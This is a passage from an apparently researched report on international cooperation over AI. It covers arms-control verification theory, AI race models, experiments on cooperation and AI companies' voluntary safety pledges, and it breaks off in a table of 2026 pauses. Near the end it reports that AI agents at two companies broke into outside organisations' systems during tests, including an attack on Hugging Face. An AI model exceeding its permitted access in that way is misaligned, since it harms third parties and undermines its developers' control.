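Some treaties worked far better than the average for their type. Hoffman's result for environmental treaties, for example, is a poor guide to the Montreal Protocol, whose designers gave members strong reasons to join, so it cannot show that a carefully designed AI treaty would fail. The success of trade treaties does not show that an AI treaty would work either, because trade treaties give each member more of what it already wants, while under a ban on superintelligence governments would give up something they expect to be extremely valuable. Fuhrmann and Lupu could use matching to compare treaty members with similar countries outside the treaty, but that method does not help here because no comparable group exists for a technology that nobody has built and that every major power might want.

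Even a large average effect may be too small when a single breach could be disastrous, as with mirror bacteria. Suppose that ten governments or companies could each build a dangerous system, and that without a treaty each has an independent 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If a treaty cut each one's chance to a sixth of that 20%, roughly the effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for nuclear weapons, the chance that at least one builds it would still be about 29%.

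## Verification: when rivals can check a limit

Statistical studies compare treaties that governments concluded, but most rivals never agree to limit their weapons at all, even though a deal could save both sides the money they spend on an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a formal model and tests it against history.

The usual explanation for why rivals rarely agree to limit arms is that each government fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a government can always prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access. The obstacle is that inspections reveal military secrets as well as cheating, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off.

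### The model

Two states, A and B, bargain over a set of disputed issues worth 1 in each period, for an unlimited number of periods. B can build new weapons, and A wants to stop it. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of the disputed issues.
2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer.
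3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in weapons.
4. If B invested, it may now have the weapons, in which case everyone finds out at once. If it doesn't have them yet, A may still detect the attempt.

The game ends in conflict if A takes a costly action or B rejects A's offer, and the conflict destroys part of what they were bargaining over. If B gets its weapons, A has to offer it more from then on.

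Without a deal, B invests in arms whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or acts to prevent it, both of which are wasteful. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share as long as A sees no sign of arming. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman obtain similar results for a version of the model in which both states can arm and monitor each other.

### A deal without inspections

Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so A relies on its own spies and satellites. B will keep to a deal only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. This is possible when

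δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

- δ is the weight both states give to the next period compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment gives B its new weapons.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, the total value that a deal saves compared with what the two states would get if it collapsed.
- k is what B pays for one period of investment.
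- W is what B can expect once it has the weapons.
- V is what B can expect if the deal collapses and it has no new weapons.

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating, which is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. A can offer B at most S for complying. B loses this reward if its investment succeeds (probability λ), because everyone then knows about it, or if the investment fails and A detects it (probability τ(1−λ)).

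If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 1 and W−V = 3, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.44. The penalty is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.18 + 0.72τ. The deal holds only if τ is at least 0.26/0.72, or about 0.36. A can therefore deter B while missing almost two-thirds of unsuccessful attempts in any one period. But the required detection rate depends heavily on the prize, and would rise to about 61% if W−V were 4.

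Better technical skills raise λ, so a country with an advanced nuclear industry needs closer watching than one without. τ is lower when a weapon resembles civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit in this way than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't look like merchant ships.

### How inspections can wreck a deal

If A's own intelligence is too poor, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Inspections may also improve A's prospects in a conflict, because A learns where B is weak.

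The same example can illustrate both effects. With δ = 0.9, the disputed issues are worth a total of 10 over all periods. Suppose conflict would give 7 to A and 2 to B and destroy the remaining 1. Suppose also that B could expect 5 once it had its weapons, so W−V is still 3.

| | Chance of detection | A's value from conflict | B's value from conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 0.2 | 7 | 2 | No deal, because B would cheat |
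| Inspections that reveal little else | 0.6 | 7.2 | 1.8 | Deal |
| Inspections that reveal a great deal | 0.9 | 8 | 1 | No deal, because A would exploit what it learned |

In the last row, A could get 8 by attacking, so it will keep to a deal only if it gets at least 8. That leaves B at most 2 of the 10 available, but B could expect about 2.5 by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, so no deal satisfies both. With these numbers, a deal becomes impossible once inspections raise what A could get by attacking above about 7.5, even if they make detection certain.

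In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two could always make a deal, however much B wanted the weapons. With good enough monitoring, A would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of competing.

This result assumes periods short enough that B can achieve little before A can react. In the example, B has a one-in-five chance of success before A can react, and B would be tempted to cheat for a prize above about 5.6 even if detection were certain. The result is less reassuring for a technology that can advance in sudden jumps.

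### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Because nobody can measure quantities such as λ or W for a real government, Coe and Vaynman looked in archives and histories for what officials believed about cheating and inspections. They chose three settings that differ widely in period and type of weapon and together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

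By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting his own life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who toured them would also see how his guards protected him. The same agency, the Special Security Office, hid the weapons programmes and kept him safe. Most of the obstruction took place at sites like the palaces, and American officials generally took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide.

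Recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account, and Koblentz found no evidence for the older theory that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is less certain, because a 1998 American law had made Saddam's removal official policy, and some officials might have wanted him gone even if inspectors had found nothing.

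Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so rivals could track its construction through spies and newspapers, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to check because conscription gave France a large reserve of trained men and aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Inspections could have helped, as they had in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused to accept them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as one put it. The United States worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

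Coe and Vaynman compared failed Cold War negotiations with later ones on the same subject that succeeded. In 1964 the Americans proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections, which the Soviets rejected and American officials privately disliked too. By 1972 satellites could count missile launchers, and the two governments agreed to limit launchers without inspections.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles were harder because the missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night. In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded the right to inspect any site at any time. As an agreement came closer, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories, including a breakfast cereal plant.

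A narrower inspection method saved the 1987 treaty. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the permitted SS-25, and the two looked much alike from outside. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that measured part of each missile through its container. It could identify an SS-20 but revealed little about an SS-25. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation. The treaty was the first to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil, according to the Arms Control Association's *LOOKING BACK*. Soviet officials later complained that the device's images were a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

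These histories are good evidence that officials worried about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. For instance, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough for the Soviets to refuse.

### Ways to ease the trade-off

One remedy is technology that, like the X-ray device, reveals what inspectors need to know and little else. Better satellites can help too, by making inspections less necessary. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a country was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Two open societies should find agreement easier, because each already knows more about the other.

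Negotiators can also settle for less information. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that easy access to those bases could have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran might have refused any deal that included it.

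### Twenty-four weapons technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked in *Dual Use Deception* which technologies make the trade-off worst. They listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and divided those that had changed greatly over time into periods, which gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode as high or low on distinguishability and integration.

To judge distinguishability, they considered whether the military version looks different, whether its makers develop it differently, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how long it takes to convert a civilian version. When these factors conflicted, they decided which mattered most. To judge integration, they asked how many tasks the technology performs (one with few uses is niche) and how cheaply users can adopt it. They rated military and civilian integration separately.

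| | Episodes | Example | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 6 | Nuclear technology | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Distinguishable, integrated | 16 | Warships | Limits without inspections |
| Indistinguishable, integrated | 5 | Space technology since 1970 | No limits on anti-satellite weapons |

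Nuclear plants can serve civilian or military purposes, but inspectors who visit them learn little about tanks or aircraft, because nuclear work is separate from most other military activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military concern.

By contrast, a battleship's heavy guns and armour make it easy to recognise from outside, but inspectors in a shipyard could learn a great deal about the rest of the navy. When governments did need inspectors for technologies of this kind, they limited the inspectors' access. Egypt and Israel, for example, let them check weapons only in certain zones.

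### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe call the table's last category the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. For these technologies, rivals need intrusive inspections to tell military from civilian uses, but those inspections would reveal too much.

Limits on weapons in space became harder to verify as satellites improved. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies could easily identify what Soviet spacecraft were for, and the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit has no inspections. By the late 1970s spacecraft could dock with satellites, and one that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses had also come to depend on satellites for many purposes. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 but never agreed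 on one. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States insisted was civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could create unacceptable risks.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it has no effective checks and the Soviet Union broke it. That is reasonable, but a theory that predicts no agreements is hard to prove wrong if a weak agreement also counts as support for it.

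The ratings are Vaynman and Volpe's own judgments, made when they already knew which negotiations had succeeded. They say that specialised military units handle both chemical and biological weapons and that the related civilian industries are spread throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as niche and modern biotechnology as integrated. There may be good reasons for the difference, but if they had rated chemicals as they rated biotechnology, the heavily inspected Chemical Weapons Convention would have been a large exception to the dead zone.

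Five episodes are also too few to rule out other causes. For example, governments have shown little interest in limiting ordinary motor vehicles, regardless of how hard a limit would be to check. Vaynman has co-written two different explanations of the 1972 missile limits. She and Coe credit better satellites, but she and Volpe argue that changes in the rockets mattered more. Armies had moved their missiles into underground silos while space agencies kept using open launch pads, which made military and space rockets easier to tell apart. Satellites improved at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case alone which change mattered more.

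### Artificial intelligence in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI, but they expect it to fall in the dead zone. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, so inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings. Armed forces and companies will use AI for so many purposes that this access could also reveal much unrelated information. Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems to remain even after governments better understand what AI can do.

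Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what they build or own. Other states can often observe an attack without inspecting the software behind it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that nobody can respond until the damage is done, but they think this risk may be tolerable. It would be much harder to accept for a system that could do irreversible harm on its first use.

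Their data don't directly cover limits on AI chips, which later proposals rely on, because they left out anything that is only a component of a weapon, including microprocessors. They note that most such components would be hard to distinguish and widely integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. Including these components would have made the theory look stronger, but the researchers excluded them because governments had little to gain from limiting most of them. If governments came to see advanced chips as the key to a very dangerous technology, that reason for the lack of agreements would no longer apply.

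### Political upheaval as an opening

A technology's features usually change slowly, so they cannot fully explain why rivals reach agreement in one year and not another. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval often gives rivals the opportunity to agree. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

In Vaynman's theory, a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest makes rivals less sure how a government will behave. This can lead to an agreement in two ways. The first, which she calls hedging, is that states that used to trust each other informally may write their understanding down and add light monitoring, such as data exchanges. The second, which she calls risking, is that states that were sure their rival would cheat may decide a deal is now worth trying if it includes intrusive inspections.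 A government that was 90% sure its rival would cheat and is now 60% sure still expects cheating, but has more reason to test whether the rival will comply.

Vaynman's opening example is the 1987 missile treaty. That September, President Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty, which included inspections, that December.

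That case fits Vaynman's theory, but it also fits a simpler one, in which Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race and American officials gradually realised it. Vaynman replies that governments usually judge such changes poorly at the time, so their uncertainty must matter too. Upheaval can also destroy agreements, as it did when a new American president left the Iran deal. Her argument gives negotiators a reason to prepare detailed proposals in advance, because an opportunity may not last long.

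### Caps, bans and ease of checking

A modest limit is sometimes as hard to verify as a ban. To confirm that a country has no more than 100 warheads, inspectors must make sure that it has not hidden others, and they may have to search the same places they would search to confirm that it has none.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) points out that a ban is much easier to check than a cap, because a single sighting of the weapon proves a violation, while a cap requires inspectors to count weapons. But Coe and Vaynman note that a ban requires a better chance of detecting small violations, because ten hidden warheads matter far more if the other side has none than if it has 100.

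How easy a limit is to check can depend more on which activity it covers than on whether it is a cap or a ban. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. The material comes from a few large plants that work slowly. Building the bombs is a smaller job that a government could do quickly at any of its military bases, so inspectors would need to see much more. The ban on producing the material is therefore easier to check, even though it is stricter and stops the process earlier.

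A total ban can remove the need to distinguish military from civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have forbidden all motor vehicles between the world wars. Any truck would have been a violation, and spies could probably have checked compliance without inspectors. Nobody wanted this, because the loss to the civilian economy would have been enormous. Their model leaves out such losses, and they say the subject needs more research.

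A ban on superintelligence would have only part of this advantage. It would forbid the technology for every purpose, so inspectors would not have to determine whether a system was military. They would still have to distinguish forbidden work from the closely related development of permitted AI. Extending the ban to more AI development would make violations easier to recognise, but it would also take away more products that people want to keep.

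## Races and group norms: models and laboratory experiments

Coe and Vaynman model whether two rivals can check each other's compliance with a deal. Other models start without a deal and show how much safety competing developers give up when each gains by going faster. Experiments test whether people behave as such models predict, and whether letting them talk to or fine one another changes the result.

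### A race in which the winner sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk. When µ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

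A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and a win is worth 0.5, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its level, and the choices form a Nash equilibrium. If both teams chose any higher level, each would gain by lowering its own. At the equilibrium, the chance of disaster is 50% and each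 team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe.

The formulas that Armstrong and his colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
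| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity always makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers, joint projects and shared discoveries. However, more teams do not add danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

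The model's most surprising result is that knowing the teams' capabilities raises the risk. Suppose two teams with e = 1 have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and both know it. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, because if it took more care, the other team could win by taking no precautions. When teams know the race is close, the leader has to take large risks to stay ahead.

The teams in this model cannot make agreements, so the result is not an argument against the openness that verification requires. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, with the opposite result. Two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The firms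 can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The finding about the number of teams has more support. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a more fragmented industry also spends more of its resources on speed.

### Penalties, rewards and pledges

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have built a series of models in which developers learn from one another's success. In the first, *To regulate or not* (2019), two developers race over many rounds. A safe developer gives up some payoff each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and moves faster, at speed s. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whoever earned more.

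The outcome depends on p, the chance that a developer who always ignores precautions suffers the setback. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so the pair does better by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize, so ignoring precautions is tempting even when it is bad for the pair. Safe conduct spreads without help only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

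| Chance of a setback (p) | Better for the pair | What spreads without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Regulation is useful only in the middle range of risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them, but who lose some speed themselves by doing so. If the penalty is severe enough to stop the rival completely, safe conduct prevails throughout the middle range. But when developers can impose strong penalties without losing much speed, they also become cautious in the lowest range, where the pair would have done better by taking risks. Rewards that make safe developers faster, such as shared knowledge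 or staff, can avoid this side effect in several of the cases studied. Rewards are the less risky choice for a regulator who doesn't know how dangerous the technology is.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposed another solution to the same problem. Before the race, two developers can pledge to be safe, and the pledge counts only if both make it. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can punish them, but a developer who never pledged is free to take risks.

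In the lowest range, developers who openly refuse to pledge do best, so useful innovation continues. In much of the middle range, the most successful developers pledge, keep their word, punish cheats and take risks only when a rival won't pledge, so a developer who refuses cannot exploit their caution. Pledges do better than blanket penalties when those penalties are so effective that they suppress useful risks, or too weak to make the middle range safe. Pledges still need a reasonably effective punishment, because otherwise some developers sign and cheat.

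These conclusions depend heavily on who suffers from a setback. *To regulate or not* assumes that only the unsafe developer does, and the later models keep that assumption. This is reasonable for a company that ruins its own product, but not for an AI system that harms everyone. If outsiders shared the loss, recklessness would benefit society under a narrower range of conditions. Letting developers stay out of the pledge would also look much less attractive, because the most reckless developer could decline it and cause a catastrophe alone.

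The models also simplify by treating developers as either completely safe or completely unsafe, as *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this work, notes. The overview reports that the conflict between private and common interests is much weaker when some developers have many more connections than others, which reduces the need for regulation.

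### An AI race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 340 online volunteers completed a simulated race in pairs, each playing a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and a tie split the prize.

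A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be safer with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that people who liked risk in a separate test would make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results, and their descriptions of how it differed from the others are inconsistent.

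The prize may explain why a maximum risk of 90% did not frighten people more. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback. A player who makes that choice can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for one who is safe throughout. A tiny lead was therefore worth a great deal, which would be true in a real race only if the winner took nearly everything.

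The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. When one player chose unsafe, the odds that the other would do so in the next round roughly doubled. Han's earlier work had found that adding developers who respond in kind did not affect safety, so the researchers built a new model around such players. Copying can spread caution as well as recklessness, and it gives each player a reason to worry about the other's first choice.

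The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind took more risks only when both players had just played safe, and this result was barely statistically significant. A simpler analysis found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the results do not establish cause. Players could not make binding agreements, so the experiment does not show whether they could have agreed to slow down.

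### Talk and fines over a shared resource

Older experiments did let people make agreements. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied resources such as fisheries, where each person's catch leaves less for the others. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes the experiments' design and results.

In each round, eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens to invest in a shared resource or in an alternative with a fixed return. The group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Self-interest, however, would lead each player to invest eight, or 64 altogether, which would produce only 39% of the best possible yield.

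In some versions, players could talk face to face, either once or before every round, but nobody enforced their agreements. In others, players saw how much each numbered participant had invested and could pay a fee to fine any of them. With 25 tokens each, the groups achieved the following:

| Condition | Share of best possible yield | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21% | 21% |
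| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion left players worse off than no fines. Players used them too often, sometimes against people they suspected of having fined them. After a discussion, they had an agreed standard to enforce. In groups that voted for fines, players broke the agreement 4% of the time, compared with 25% after a single discussion without fines.

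Unenforced promises, which economists often dismiss as "cheap talk", helped a great deal here. Another researcher, Robert Moir, tested whether discussion helped simply by telling players the best strategy. When he gave them that strategy himself, their behaviour improved for only one round. Discussion seems to work mainly because people make promises, see others keep them and scold those who don't.

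The highest figure may partly reflect self-selection, since the groups that voted for fines may already have been more cooperative. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, separated the two influences better. They compared 40 groups that either voted on conservation rules or had rules imposed, with or without the power to enforce those rules. Cooperation was strongest in groups that could both vote on the rules and enforce them.

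Field research gives some support to these results. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, cites large studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests around the world, which found that governments do not always manage such resources better than the people who use them. But farmers who share a canal can watch one another and expect to need the same water next year. AI developers are less able to watch one another and have less reason to expect that they will keep depending on a shared resource.

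### A danger point that nobody can locate

Some people fear that AI will become uncontrollable at a particular level of capability. This differs from the danger in a shared fishery, where each extra catch does a little more harm. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) tested how groups deal with a danger with a threshold, using climate change as the example.

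Each player in a group of ten had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Suppose each player plans to contribute 15 chips, at a cost of €6. A player who withholds a €1 chip saves €0.95 but loses €15. So once players trust the others to do their part, cooperating is in their own interest.

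The researchers then made the danger point uncertain, so it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip was worth €0.20 to its contributor (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the ordinary €0.05) and €2 to the whole group. The more valuable chips cost €1 each, so a player who contributed one lost €0.80, even though the group gained.

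Groups that knew the danger point generally managed to avoid it. When they were uncertain where it was, cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost inevitable. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. People still contributed more with an uncertain danger point than they would have with none, but they tended to contribute less than they had pledged.

The amount of uncertainty matters too. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would fail to avoid the danger once uncertainty passed a certain level, and their experiments strongly supported this. With the payoffs above, that level is reached when the range of possible danger points is about 16 chips wide. In a narrower range, each €1 chip a player contributes reduces that player's own expected loss by at least €1. Better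 science could therefore make restraint easier by narrowing the range, even if it did not locate the danger exactly.

People also have to believe that the danger is serious. In an earlier game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), groups of six that missed a savings target had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing their remaining money. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. Experts disagree about both the size of the risk from AI and where the danger begins, so developers face a harder problem than the players in either game.

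### From the laboratory to states and companies

Ostrom's players earned only $15 to $25 each, and her results suggest that higher stakes would make agreements weaker. When players had 10 tokens each, repeated discussion raised the yield from 34% to 99% of the maximum. When they had 25 tokens and could do more damage by cheating, the yield with repeated discussion reached only 73%.

The players were also alike, and the computer showed them everyone's investments exactly and at no cost. Countries and companies differ in what they want and in how far ahead they are, and they can hide their work. But they can also sign contracts and hire inspectors, which the players could not do, so the experiments do not always overstate how well people cooperate.

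A little cheating was also harmless in the resource game, where groups could earn 90% of the maximum even though players broke 4% of their agreements. That rate of cheating would be far too high if a single breach could cause a disaster.

These effects are therefore more likely to apply to AI in direction than in size. Developers who meet regularly should find restraint easier than those who only watch one another, and penalties will probably work better if developers have helped to choose them. That is a reason to negotiate limits with the companies and states that must obey them, although they will probably press for weak limits.

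The danger-point experiments also suggest that a clear limit, such as a compute threshold, can be useful even if it is partly arbitrary. Nobody knows how much computing power would produce an uncontrollable system, but an agreement can specify exactly where penalties begin, which gives developers a definite loss to avoid. This works only if others can detect a breach and are willing to punish it, and if the limit is low enough to leave a margin for error.

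## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

Players in Ostrom's experiments cooperated best when they could talk, choose their own rules and fine anyone who broke them. Since 2023, frontier AI companies have talked to one another and written their own rules, but for most of that time nobody could fine them for breaking those rules.

### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. Among other things, they promised to have outside experts test their models before release, guard the models' weights against theft and report publicly on what their systems could do. Nine more companies joined later.

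Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was just over half, and 11 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Wang's team counted only what the companies had made public, so a company that guarded its weights well but never described how would also have scored zero.

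At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025 explaining which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By late 2025, twelve of the 20 had published one. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and scored them between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most signatories therefore kept the part of the promise that outsiders could easily check, but their frameworks were weak.

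### How a conditional pause pledge works

The Seoul promise borrowed from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which other large developers had already imitated. A pledge of this kind works as follows:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It lists the safeguards that a model with this capability requires, such as stronger protection against theft and filters that block dangerous requests.
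3. It tests new models for the capability.
4. If a model has the capability and the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back until they are. Under the strictest pledges it also stops training.

A commitment to pause if a model crosses a set threshold doesn't restrict a company until that happens, so companies can sign early. It also sets a condition for starting again. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

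A company can also change its own rules. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025, Anthropic's evaluators found that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices make biological weapons. The company applied its stricter safeguards and released the model, much as its policy intended. But in 2023 it had promised to define the next level of danger by this point, including detailed warning signs to test for. It had since replaced that promise with a vaguer one, and a spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated.

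### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to stop. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, while the new one also depends on how far behind its rivals are. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

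Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some safeguards planned for stronger models, such as security against theft by foreign governments, were probably more than one company could achieve alone, and Congress had passed no law that would bind the others. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. On this view, if the most careful developers pause, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances.

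Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The condition about a lead has a more basic flaw, because if every company adopted it in a close race, none would ever have to stop. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take the largest risks when the race is close. Anthropic's argument is strongest if a company that paused alone would only lose ground. But a halt by a leading company might also convince governments that the danger is real.

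### The halts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work. The table also includes restraint for other reasons.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Whether rivals followed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Anthropic also paused work, after its own incidents | OpenAI's own decision |
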